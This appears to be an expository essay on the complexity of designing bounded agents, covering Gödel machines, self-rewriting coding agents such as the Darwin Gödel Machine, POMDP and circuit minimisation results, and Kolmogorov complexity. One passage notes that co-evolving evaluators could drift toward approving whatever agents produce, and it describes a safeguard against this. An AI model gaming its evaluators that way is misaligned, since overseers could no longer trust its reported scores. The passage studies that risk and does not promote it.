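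In Russell and Subramanian's terms, AIXItl needs a machine about $2^l$ times faster than the one that runs the programs it competes with. This factor is roughly the number of programs. Russell and Subramanian's designer searches once and installs the result, whereas AIXItl runs all the candidates again at every decision.

### The Gödel machine

AIXItl's long preparation can waste time. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, imagines an environment in which an agent earns the most by pressing a lever repeatedly. Every moment of preparation loses reward, and a short proof could show that the agent should stop preparing and start pressing. AIXItl cannot make this change because its procedure is fixed. Schmidhuber proposes an agent that can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs.

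This Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for acting, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, the utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The proof searcher looks for a proof that carrying out a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program unchanged. The machine carries out the rewrite as soon as the searcher finds such a proof.

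The option of leaving the program unchanged includes continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof shows that rewriting now is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher might find. Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal in this sense. Such proofs don't always require calculating expected utilities. For example, if the machine will run for years, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the second it takes to install the change.

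The proof does not show that the new program is the best one its machine can run. A better program may exist, but the searcher might never find it, or its advantage might not follow from the axioms. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, a proved improvement may make the agent worse. If the machine finds no proof, it keeps its initial program, however bad. Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments no such proof is possible, and that a real machine can use only the proofs it finds within its limited time and memory.

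### Replacing the proof with a test

For present-day AI systems, the main obstacle is the lack of proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to such a system will help. For example, a new testing tool may help one coding agent but confuse another, depending on how the underlying language model was trained. Their system instead tests each change on programming tasks.

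The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. At each iteration, the system selects an agent from an archive. The agent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be selected, but the archive keeps even agents that score worse than their parents.

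After 80 iterations, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The successful changes included adding more precise editing tools and making several attempts before choosing one. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that line.

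The tests are much weaker evidence than a proof. The system tests promising agents on 60 SWE-bench tasks, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points for an agent that solves half of them. It tests the leading agents on 200 tasks, which lowers the error to about 3.5 points. But the improvements carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original agent scored 19 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

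A high score also does not guarantee that an agent will produce good successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects agents by the pooled success rate of all their descendants. Its best agent scored 56.7 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 50 and 53.3 per cent for two earlier methods, which are gaps of only four tasks and two. The paper also proves that knowing exactly how good an agent's descendants could become would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. But the theorem assumes that proofs take no time, which removes the main difficulty of the original machine.

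Later systems use more of the available evidence or change what counts as evidence:

- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, base edits on comparisons between several tasks or several agents, instead of on a single failure. With a small open model, their system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent.
- AIDE², which *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes briefly, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. This is closer to the Gödel machine's rule, with a test in place of the proof.
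- Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluators evolve along with the agents. Their coding agent passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75 per cent when the evaluator was fixed.

Evolving evaluators could gradually come to approve whatever the agents produce. Iacob and colleagues guard against this by comparing evaluators on a fixed set of correct or human judgements. If each estimate of an evaluator's quality is within $\eta$ of the truth, the chosen evaluator is at most $2\eta$ worse than the best candidate. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in Russell and Subramanian's bound for learned procedures.

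The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to decide what to improve. Adding a second procedure to improve the first would lead to a regress like the one Lipman studied. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the improvement procedure in the program that the agent edits. The agents learned to predict whether human reviewers had accepted research papers, with 71 per cent accuracy on new papers. The initial agent scored 0, partly because it did not answer in the required format. Improvement procedures that evolved on paper review and robotics also helped with grading mathematics. The experiments used fixed tests and a fixed language model, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say the results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

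### Does the constant bring back the whole search?

Critics can object that universal search takes as long as the exhaustive search it was supposed to avoid. There are up to $2^{100}$ programs of 100 bits, and Levin's factor for such a program is also $2^{100}$. This factor stays constant as inputs grow, but that is little help to a designer with one machine and one set of environments, who has only a single problem to solve.

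Proponents largely accept this. Hutter suspected that the search for asymptotically fastest programs usually leads to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. Levin stresses that the theory ignores constant factors "completely". He asks whether every algorithm for the hardest search problems can be made ten times faster on infinitely many inputs, but his theorem cannot settle this because it holds only up to a constant factor.

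The main reply is that the search can divide its time among programs by something other than their length. *The New AI* describes a version that starts with any probability distribution $P$ over programs and gives program $p$ a share $P(p)$ of the time, so the factor becomes $1/P(p)$. If earlier experience raises the probability of the right program from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-20}$, the factor falls from about $10^{30}$ to about a million.

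One way to gain such experience is to reuse solutions. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver spends half its time on programs that begin with its most recent solution and the other half on fresh ones. Suppose that solution is 90 bits long and a new task needs it followed by 10 new bits. A search from scratch could take $2^{100}$ times as long as running the finished program. Starting from the earlier solution, the method takes at most $8 \times 2^{10}$, or 8,192, times as long. The factor of 8 covers the time spent on fresh programs and other overheads. Because the method also tries fresh programs, it loses little if the old solution is useless.

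Language models provide a much richer search order because they give high probability to edits that resemble useful code in their training data. There are about $10^{96}$ possible edits of 40 characters at 8 bits each, yet the Darwin Gödel Machine found large improvements after generating only 80 new agents. Much of the search time has therefore moved into training the model and into the human work that produced the data.

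No search order can make every program easy to find, because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. At most $2^{20}$ programs, about a million, can have a probability of $2^{-20}$ or more. Learning helps when new problems have solutions similar to old ones, but it makes unfamiliar solutions harder to find. *The New AI* also notes that changes to the search order need not be optimal. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives every agent in its archive some chance of selection, so with unlimited time it could reach any program that the model has some chance of writing, but if that chance is $2^{-100}$, the expected number of attempts is $2^{100}$.

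## Is designing a bounded agent harder than solving its decision problem?

On the second view, an agent's limits make the designer's task harder than the agent's own decisions. On the third, they can make the task manageable, because a restricted machine has fewer programs to search. We can test these claims by keeping the environment and its description fixed and comparing the search for the best agent without any limits with the search for the best agent of a restricted kind, such as one with no memory. The best unlimited agent takes the best action in every situation, so finding it means solving the whole decision problem. The restricted search can be easier, equally hard or harder, depending on the environment.

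### Easier: agents without memory

Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, asked whether a designer can build an agent that is certain to reach a goal. In their model, the environment has a finite list of states and the agent has a finite list of actions. A polynomial-time program determines which states can come next, given the whole history and the agent's next action. Several states may be possible, and the agent must reach the goal whichever occurs. The agent may take at most as many actions as there are state-action pairs.

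If the agent can remember its whole history, this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Stewart's *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* explains the problem as a game in which the agent and the environment take turns, and the designer must determine whether the agent has a winning strategy. Laurence and colleagues proved that the problem drops to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the agent must be reactive, choosing each action based only on the current state.

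To show that the reactive problem is as hard as any at that level, they turn a logical formula with variables $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ into an environment:

1. The environment starts in a state called $x_1$, where the agent chooses "true" or "false" as the value of $x_1$.
2. The next state is either "$y_1$ is true" or "$y_1$ is false", and the agent has no control over which.
3. The only action available there is "continue", which leads to the state $x_2$, and the pattern repeats.
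4. After $y_n$, the only action is "evaluate". It leads to the goal if the chosen values make the formula true, and to a dead end if they don't.

A reactive agent always takes the same action in a given state, such as $x_2$, so it fixes the values of the $x$ variables in advance. It is certain to reach the goal exactly when these values make the formula true for every setting of the $y$ variables. An algorithm that could determine whether a successful reactive agent exists would therefore also determine, for any such formula, whether some choice of $x$ values makes it true for every setting of the $y$ variables.

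The complexity of the design problem depends on whether the agent has memory. Suppose the formula is true whenever $x_2$ equals $y_1$. An agent with full memory can copy $y_1$ and always succeed. A reactive agent reaches the state $x_2$ with no record of $y_1$, so it cannot guarantee success. A designer looking for an agent with full memory has to consider a choice of $x_1$, both values of $y_1$, a choice of $x_2$ for each value, and so on. This long alternation of choices and responses raises the problem's complexity to PSPACE.

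The restriction also keeps the program short. With 1,000 states and 16 actions, a reactive agent's table takes 4,000 bits. An agent with full memory may need a separate action for every history, and if the environment can respond in two ways at each step, there are about a trillion histories after 40 steps.

Letting the agent remember a fixed number $k$ of recent states and actions doesn't change the complexity class, but it makes the table much longer. With 100 state-action pairs and $k = 3$, the table has about a million entries.

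### Equally hard: deterministic environments

If each action has only one possible result, the problem is NP-complete with or without memory. It is in NP because a successful agent is a short proof that success is possible, and one run is enough to check it. Laurence and colleagues prove hardness with an environment in which the agent sets the variables of a formula one by one and reaches the goal if the formula is true. Removing the agent's memory doesn't make the problem easier because it has no alternating choices even with memory.

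An agent with memory can do things a reactive agent can't, even though the two are equally difficult to design. For example, if the only route to the goal passes through the same junction twice, turning left the first time and right the second, only the agent with memory can follow it.

### From tractable to undecidable

For agents with full memory, the difficulty depends much more on the environment than on the number of states. Stewart proved that the problem remains PSPACE-complete with only three states and two actions. One state is the goal, and the other two let each of the environment's responses add one bit to the history, so the history can encode a whole game.

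With only one state besides the goal, all unfinished runs look the same except for the agent's actions. A list of actions is therefore a complete plan, and the problem drops to NP. With three states and a single action, the agent has nothing to choose, and one run that misses the goal proves the answer is no. This problem is coNP-complete, but with two states and one action it is in P.

Longer runs also make the problem harder. If runs can last $2^b$ steps instead of $b$, the problem with three states and two actions can need exponential memory. Stewart notes that if runs can last forever, it is undecidable whether an agent can avoid a bad state permanently. The environment's program can then carry out an unlimited computation, as in the earlier example of the two doors. According to Laurence and colleagues, it is also undecidable whether an agent can eventually reach a goal, even if the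 environment is deterministic and the agent follows a fixed sequence of actions without observing anything.

In environments at the other extreme, the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Wooldridge and Dunne showed in earlier work that designing an agent with full memory for these environments takes polynomial time. The designer can work backwards from the goal, marking a state as safe if it has an action that is certain to lead to the goal or to a state already marked safe, until no more states qualify.

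### Harder: short plans and blind agents

Restricting the allowed plans can make an easy planning problem much harder. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to the next state with known probabilities that depend only on the current state. If the agent can observe the state and the input lists all the states, finding the best action for every state takes polynomial time. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that finding the best plan with a limited number of steps is NP-hard in the same environments.

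Their proof also uses a logical formula, this one with several clauses that must all be true. The environment picks one clause at random. The agent then sets the variables one at a time and reaches the goal if its settings make that clause true. An agent that can respond to every state sees which clause was picked and sets one variable to satisfy it. A plan with only enough steps to set each variable once is too short to include different responses to different clauses, so the same settings have to satisfy them all.

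For example, a formula might have the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". An agent that sees the clause always succeeds. Every setting of x and y makes exactly one of the four clauses false, so the best short plan succeeds three times out of four. In general, some short plan is certain to succeed exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The difficulty disappears again if the plan can be long enough to have a step for every state.

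Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, studied an even simpler agent, a blind one that observes and remembers nothing and draws every action from the same probability distribution. They proved that finding the best distribution is NP-hard by a reduction from the problem of finding a given number of mutually unconnected nodes in a graph where every node has exactly three neighbors.

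The agent is like a host who invites one person from the network each day. The host incurs a penalty of 1 if today's guest is the same person as yesterday's guest or a friend of that person. If the network has more than four people, a host who remembers yesterday's guest can always avoid the penalty by inviting a stranger to that person. A blind host draws each day's guest independently, so it incurs the penalty whenever two consecutive draws produce the same person or two friends.

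The blind host does best by choosing each member of the largest group of mutual strangers with equal probability. If this group has 20 members, two draws pick the same person one time in 20, so the average penalty is 0.05, apart from a fixed amount that depends on the random first guest. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, no other distribution does better. We could therefore use the lowest possible penalty to calculate the size of the largest group of mutual strangers, which is NP-hard to find.

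A blind agent that cannot use randomness has to repeat one action forever. Designing it is trivial, because there are only as many candidates as actions. The design problem is therefore easy for an agent that sees everything, hard for a blind agent that can use randomness, and easy again for a blind agent that cannot.

Laurence and colleagues give another example, in which an agent that receives no observations follows a fixed sequence of actions and must reach one state while avoiding another. When the next state depends only on the current state and the action, an agent that observes the state can again find its actions by working backwards. Without observations, the problem is PSPACE-hard. The designer has to keep track of every set of states the environment might be in, and 30 states have about a billion such sets.

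### Harder: players with few states

Game theorists found a similar effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, they might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector might get 5 and the cooperator 0. Each strategy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the other player's move determines its next state.

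Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that finding the best reply to known automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed. A player who knows an opponent's automaton can work out its state after every round, so the player can treat the opponent as an environment with a small number of visible states. But ten opponents with ten states each form an environment with 10 billion states, and Gilboa proved that the problem is hard when the number of players can grow.

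*On players with a bounded number of states* (Papadimitriou, 1992) showed that the problem against a single opponent becomes NP-complete if the replying automaton has a limited number of states. Suppose the opponent cooperates for as long as the player repeats the pattern cooperate, cooperate, defect, and defects forever after any deviation. A player with three states can follow the pattern and average 11/3 points a round. A player with two states can't repeat a pattern of length three while the opponent's moves stay the same, so it has to break the pattern and can then average at most 1 point in the long run. Against an opponent with more states, a designer with too few states has to choose which of the opponent's states to treat alike.

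Uncertainty about the opponent has a similar effect. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games with mixed strategies* (Ben-Porath, 1990) considers a player who knows only the probabilities of various opposing automata. Finding a best reply is then intractable, and so is checking whether a given automaton is one, so even a designer who has found the best program may be unable to certify it. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time if the number of possible opponents is known in advance.

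The difficulty also depends on how the opponent is described. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* (2017) considers opponents whose strategies are programs that run in time polynomial in the number of rounds, instead of automata with listed states. It finds that computing a best reply to such a program in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is NP-complete. This matches the result for deterministic environments whose next state depends on the whole history.

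### Hidden states and compact descriptions

Most agents observe only part of their environment. Theorists model this with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent receives signals that may not reveal the state. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, summarises the main results. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Madani, Hanks and Condon later showed that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited.

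Restricting the agent makes both problems much easier. A controller is an automaton that uses the agent's observations to select actions. Littman and colleagues showed that finding the best controller of a limited size is NP-complete, even when the controller runs forever. A controller with 20 internal states in an environment with 1,000 states forms a combined system with only 20,000 states. The designer can calculate the controller's exact value by solving linear equations, so the controller itself is a short proof that its value is attainable. An unrestricted agent may need ever more memory to keep track of what its observations imply, in which case no such finite system describes it.

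Littman showed in 1994 that the problem is also NP-complete for controllers that respond only to the latest observation. These results assume that the controller is deterministic. Allowing random actions can improve performance, but it may leave the designer without a short proof that a controller can reach a given target. Vlassis and colleagues constructed environments in which the best probabilities depend on square roots. In these environments, deciding whether a controller can reach the target means deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number. When they wrote, nobody had shown that even this problem is in NP, despite at least 35 years of attempts.

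The general problem for random controllers is to decide whether some real numbers satisfy a system of polynomial inequalities. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes the corresponding complexity class, the existential theory of the reals, which lies between NP and PSPACE. It is easier to decide whether controllers with little memory can bring the probability of reaching a goal arbitrarily close to 1. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that a "yes" answer here has a short proof.

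Restricting the agent to short plans also makes planning easier when the environment has too many states to list. Littman and colleagues studied environments described by on-off variables. Even if the agent can see all of them, finding an unrestricted policy for a polynomial number of steps is PSPACE-complete, because the best action may differ in every state.

For short plans, the problem is complete for the class NP<sup>PP</sup>. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of a very large number of possibilities satisfy a condition, and deciding whether a plan succeeds more than half the time is one example. NP<sup>PP</sup> adds the choice of a plan before that calculation. This class contains the whole polynomial hierarchy but lies inside PSPACE, so restricting the problem to short plans helps much less than it does when the input lists the states.

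### Dividing an agent into parts

The largest increase in difficulty comes from restricting communication rather than size. Suppose an agent has two parts that receive different observations and cannot share them, though the observations together reveal the state. A single agent that received both would face an ordinary Markov decision process, solvable in polynomial time. Allen reports that Bernstein and colleagues showed that designing the two separate parts is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

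The proof uses the problem of covering a huge square board with tiles whose edges must match. Each of the agent's two parts receives the location of one square and must choose a tile for it. Neither receives the other's location, so their answers are certain to be compatible only if both follow the same valid covering of the whole board. If one part received both locations, it could choose two compatible tiles even when no valid covering existed.

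The board's side length takes only a few digits to write down, but the covering can have exponentially many tiles. A designer who also limited both parts to short programs would face a problem in NP, since one could write down the programs and evaluate them together.

### Why limits sometimes help and sometimes hurt

The table compares the results. "Listed" means that the input lists every state, and "compact" means that it describes the states with on-off variables.

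| Environment and its encoding | Unrestricted agent | Restricted agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on history, several outcomes possible; states listed, transitions given by a program; bounded runs | PSPACE-complete | Reactive: complete for the second level of the hierarchy | Easier |
| The same, but deterministic | NP-complete | Reactive: NP-complete | Equal |
| Markov decision process, state visible; listed | P-complete | Limited plan size: NP-complete | Harder |
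| The same, with discounted costs | Polynomial | Blind and random: NP-hard, in PSPACE | Harder |
| Known opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma; automaton listed | Polynomial | Limited number of states: NP-complete | Harder |
| POMDP, polynomial number of steps; listed | PSPACE-complete | Limited plan size: NP-complete | Easier |
| POMDP, unlimited steps; listed | Undecidable | Limited controller size: NP-complete | Easier |
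| Markov decision process, state visible, polynomial number of steps; compact | PSPACE-complete | Short plan: NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete | Easier |
| The same, with unlimited steps | EXP-complete | Short plan with loops: PSPACE-complete | Easier |
| Two sets of observations that together reveal the state, limited steps; listed | Polynomial | Two parts that cannot communicate: NEXP-complete | Harder |

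EXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Most of the differences in the table depend on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, but theorists have proved two of them. An undecidable problem is harder than one in NP, and NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Size limits tend to push design problems towards the same level of difficulty, however hard the unrestricted problem is. If every permitted agent has a short description, the designer must decide whether some short description passes an evaluation. Littman and colleagues point out that this problem is no harder than NP with the evaluation as a subroutine. If the evaluation takes polynomial time, the problem is in NP. If it requires checking every possible run, as it does for Laurence and colleagues' reactive agents, the problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If it requires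 counting successful outcomes, the problem is in NP<sup>PP</sup>.

Problems that are above this level without a size limit become easier with one, because the designer commits to a short program before the environment responds. This replaces a long alternation of choices and responses with one choice and one evaluation.

Problems below this level can become harder because the limit removes the structure that made them easy. In a listed Markov decision process with visible states, the designer can choose the best action for each state separately. When several states must share an action, a change that helps in one may hurt in another. The designer then has to look for the best compromise over the whole environment, as the short plan needed settings that satisfied every clause.

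### What this settles between the second and third views

The second view holds where the agent's decisions are easy once it has the relevant information, as in the problems of choosing tests and adapting architectures discussed earlier, but it is wrong as a general rule. In one of Laurence and colleagues' environments, an agent that worked out its own best move could face a PSPACE-hard problem at every step, while a designer who installs a reactive program solves an easier problem, and only once. The same is true of many POMDPs and compactly described environments, which are more realistic than environments given as a short list of fully visible states.

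This supports the third view less than it might seem to, because the restricted problem in every row of the table is still at least NP-hard. Even a machine that can run only short programs may have too many to search, so a designer who wants a polynomial-time method needs a restriction that leaves very few candidates or keeps the choices separable. Russell and Subramanian's lists of decision procedures have separable choices when deadlines follow a simple distribution, because each procedure adds a calculable amount to the value of the list before it. A restricted search may also be easier but find a worse agent. In the environment where $x_2$ must equal $y_1$, a designer restricted to reactive agents can more easily learn that none is certain to succeed, but an agent with one bit of memory would succeed every time.

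## Do the barriers survive when the machine is finite?

The undecidability proofs of the first view require unlimited memory in either the agent or its environment. If both are finite, a designer can always work out which program is best. The remaining question is how much computation this takes, and most answers depend on conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

### Deciding by exhaustion

Suppose a machine has $b$ bits of working memory and its environment has $m$ states. A configuration consists of the memory's contents and the environment's state, so there are at most $2^b m$ configurations. If the machine and the environment both follow fixed rules, a run of more than $2^b m$ steps must return to an earlier configuration and then cycle forever, like the button-pressing agent with limited memory. The designer only has to simulate the run until a configuration repeats. A long-run average score equals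 the average over one cycle. If the environment is random, the designer can calculate the expected score by solving a finite system of linear equations.

Doing this for every program that fits in $L$ bits of program memory takes up to about $2^{L+b}\,m$ simulated steps. With 20 bits for the program, 20 bits of working memory and 1,000 environment states, that is about $10^{15}$ steps, or 13 days for a computer that simulates a billion steps a second. Ten more bits in each memory raise the time to more than 36,000 years.

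Finiteness also guarantees that a proof of optimality exists, because the record of the exhaustive search is such a proof. ZFC cannot prove that the winner of the 215-state busy beaver contest is optimal, but the machines in that contest have an unlimited tape. Chaitin's limit on proving that a program is the shortest also disappears if programs have a deadline, because a designer can run every shorter program until the deadline. But checking such a record takes as much work as repeating the search, so it is of little use as a certificate.

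Limiting the agent's memory makes the halting problem decidable, but it remains intractable under standard conjectures. The button-pressing program built from a Turing machine T is optimal exactly when T never halts. If the agent has $b$ bits of memory, T's tape must fit in them, so the question becomes whether T ever halts on a tape of that size. This problem is PSPACE-complete. The designer needs little memory to solve it, since a counter with slightly more than $b$ bits is enough to detect when T has run too long to halt, but the simulation may take about $2^b$ steps.

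### The smallest formula

To see whether any method is much faster than exhaustive search, we can consider a much simpler problem, in which the designer already knows the right response to every situation and only the program's size is limited. The task is then to find the smallest program with a given behaviour.

Logical formulas are a simple kind of program, and we can measure their size by counting variable occurrences. The formula "(x and y) or (x and z)" has size 4. The equivalent formula "x and (y or z)" has size 3, which is the minimum because the result depends on all three variables. Larger formulas rarely have such a simple proof of minimality.

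The general problem is to decide whether a given formula has an equivalent of size at most $k$. It belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy because it asks whether *some* small formula agrees with the original for *all* settings of the variables. Garey and Johnson listed its exact difficulty as an open problem in 1979. David Buchfuhrer and Christopher Umans proved in 2008 that it is complete for the second level, but only under a looser kind of reduction, which has to solve other minimisation problems along the way to work out the right value of $k$. Jaakkola (2026), in *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions*, presents a proof without this step, which the AI model GPT-Sol-6.1 discovered. ($\Sigma_2^p$ is the standard name for the second level.)

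Both proofs start from a covering problem that Umans had already shown to be complete for this level. The input is a list of conditions such that every situation satisfies at least one of them, and the problem is to decide whether some $k$ of them are enough to cover every situation. If the conditions are "x", "not x" and "y", for example, the first two are enough.

To translate this into a question about formulas, we give each condition a switch $p_i$, add two more variables $q$ and $r$, and write

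$$\phi = \delta \lor \big(r \land (\lnot q \lor \lnot p_1 \lor \dots \lor \lnot p_n)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is true if at least one switch is off and some condition that holds has its switch on. Only shortening the list of switches at the end saves much space. If $\delta$ is false and some switch is off, then every condition that holds must have its switch off. In the example, either "x" or "not x" always holds, so one of their two switches is off, and the formula does not need to list the switch for "y".

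If the listed conditions did not cover every situation, the shorter formula would be wrong. We could pick a situation in which none of them holds, turn their switches on and all the others off, and set $q$ and $r$ to true. The original formula would then be true and the shorter one false. The formula therefore has to list as many switches as there are conditions in the smallest cover. The rest of Jaakkola's proof replaces single variables with groups of copies, so that some variables take up more space than others and no other rearrangement saves enough to matter.

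A formula is minimal if every smaller formula differs from it on some setting of the variables. Proving this is harder than answering the coNP question a designer faces when programs are easy to evaluate, because even comparing two formulas requires checking every setting of their variables.

### The smallest circuit

Evaluation becomes easy if the designer is given a complete table of the desired behaviour. In the minimum circuit size problem, the table lists the right output for every input, and the designer has to decide whether any circuit with at most $k$ gates produces it. (A circuit, unlike a formula, can reuse intermediate results.) With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the table has about a million entries. Checking a circuit takes one run per entry, so the total time is polynomial in the size of the table and the problem is in NP.

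Despite decades of work, nobody has determined whether it is also NP-hard. A reduction from satisfiability would have to turn every formula without a solution into a table that no small circuit can produce. Most tables are like this, because there are far more tables than small circuits, but this counting argument does not identify a particular one. Cody Murray and Ryan Williams proved in 2015 that an ordinary NP-hardness proof would also show that some exponential-time problems have no fast randomised algorithm that never errs, which was already an open problem.

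In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that the partial version is NP-hard under randomised reductions. In this version the table has blank entries, for which the circuit may output anything. This is closer to designing a bounded agent, because a designer does not care what the agent would do in situations it will never face. Hirahara proved a similar result for finding a small program that fits a set of examples.

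The full version appears to remain open in early December 2026. *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October, and none of their titles mentions it.

Some evidence about related problems has weakened this year. In July, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) gave hardness results that assume a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the October algorithms for 3-SAT refute. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true but now need another proof.

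### The shortest program that meets a deadline

A third stand-in for the design problem connects it to cryptography. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K^t(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of $x$. If the string-printing agent from the discussion of Chaitin's theorem must also finish within $t(n)$ steps, its best program has this length. The designer can find such a program by exhaustive search, which takes exponential time.

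A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody has published a fast method for recovering them on an ordinary computer. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is "mildly hard on average", meaning that for some polynomial $p$, no fast randomised algorithm can compute $K^t$ correctly for more than a fraction $1 - 1/p(n)$ of the strings of length $n$. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) states that this must hold for all sufficiently large $n$. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit of at least $(1+\varepsilon)n$ steps, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

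The hardness has to be mild because most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. An algorithm that always answers "about $n$" is therefore nearly right almost every time, and the difficulty lies in finding the exact length.

One half of the proof builds a one-way function out of $K^t$. The function takes a length $\ell$ and a string of bits, runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t(n)$ steps, and returns $\ell$ together with whatever the program prints. Inverting it means finding a program of length $\ell$ that prints a given string. If we could invert it, we could try each length in order, starting from $\ell = 1$, and the first program we found would be the shortest.

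An inverter that rarely fails on the function's outputs on random inputs fails on only a small fraction of all strings. This is because every string has some program at most slightly longer than itself, so a random input produces any given string with probability not much below $2^{-n}$.

The other half uses a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that expands a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a random one. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Their outputs have unusually short programs, consisting of the generator and the seed, so an algorithm for $K^t$ could recognise them. But an ordinary generator's outputs are so rare that the algorithm could be wrong about all of them and still be right about almost every string. Liu and Pass constructed a generator with enough outputs to rule this out.

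The theorem concerns hardness on typical strings, whereas NP-hardness concerns hardness on the worst ones. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) describes a later result that links the two. If NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist exactly when approximating distributional Kolmogorov complexity, a generalisation of this measure, is NP-hard.

One-way functions make it possible to generate truth tables that have small circuits but look random to any fast algorithm. A fast algorithm for computing minimum circuit size would distinguish these tables from random ones. So if one-way functions exist, the minimum circuit size problem is intractable, even if it is not NP-hard.

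### Does reading the code help?

By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's code what function it computes. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* continues the search for a similar theorem about circuits, which Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan began. Borchert and Stephan considered properties that depend only on how many inputs make a circuit output "yes". For example, if a circuit outputs "yes" in all the situations where an agent makes a mistake, and only in those, the agent makes no mistakes exactly when this number is zero.

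Deciding whether the number of inputs on which a circuit outputs "yes" has a given property is hard unless the property is trivial, and the argument closely resembles Rice's. If some numbers have the property and others lack it, then it must change between two neighbouring numbers, say 7 and 8. Given a formula with at most one solution, we build a circuit that outputs "yes" on seven fixed inputs, and on an eighth if the formula has a solution. Checking the property would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in the 1980s that a fast method for formulas with at most one solution would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

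Having a circuit's code gives more information than being able only to run it. Running a circuit with 100 input bits a trillion times covers about one input in $10^{18}$, so it is unlikely to reveal a mistake that occurs on only one input. The code determines the behaviour on every input, but extracting that information may be infeasible. Similarly, Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that people can mostly study neural networks only through their inputs and outputs. This describes current understanding and is not a theorem.

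An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is unintelligible. Ideally, anyone with the rewritten code could learn only what they could have learned by running the program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs.

The counterexample combines two functions. The first returns a secret reply if it receives a secret password, and 0 otherwise. The second takes the code of any program, runs it on the password, and returns 1 if it gives the secret reply. In a decoy version, the first function always returns 0. Someone who can only run the combined program has to guess the password to distinguish it from the decoy, but someone who has the code, even obfuscated, can feed the first function to the second and check whether the result is 1.

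Circuits accept only inputs of a fixed length, so the first function's code may not fit into the second. Barak and colleagues solved this with an encryption scheme that lets anyone who has the code run it on the hidden password one gate at a time. The scheme requires one-way functions, so if these exist, some questions about circuits are easy to answer from the code but infeasible to answer by only running the circuits.

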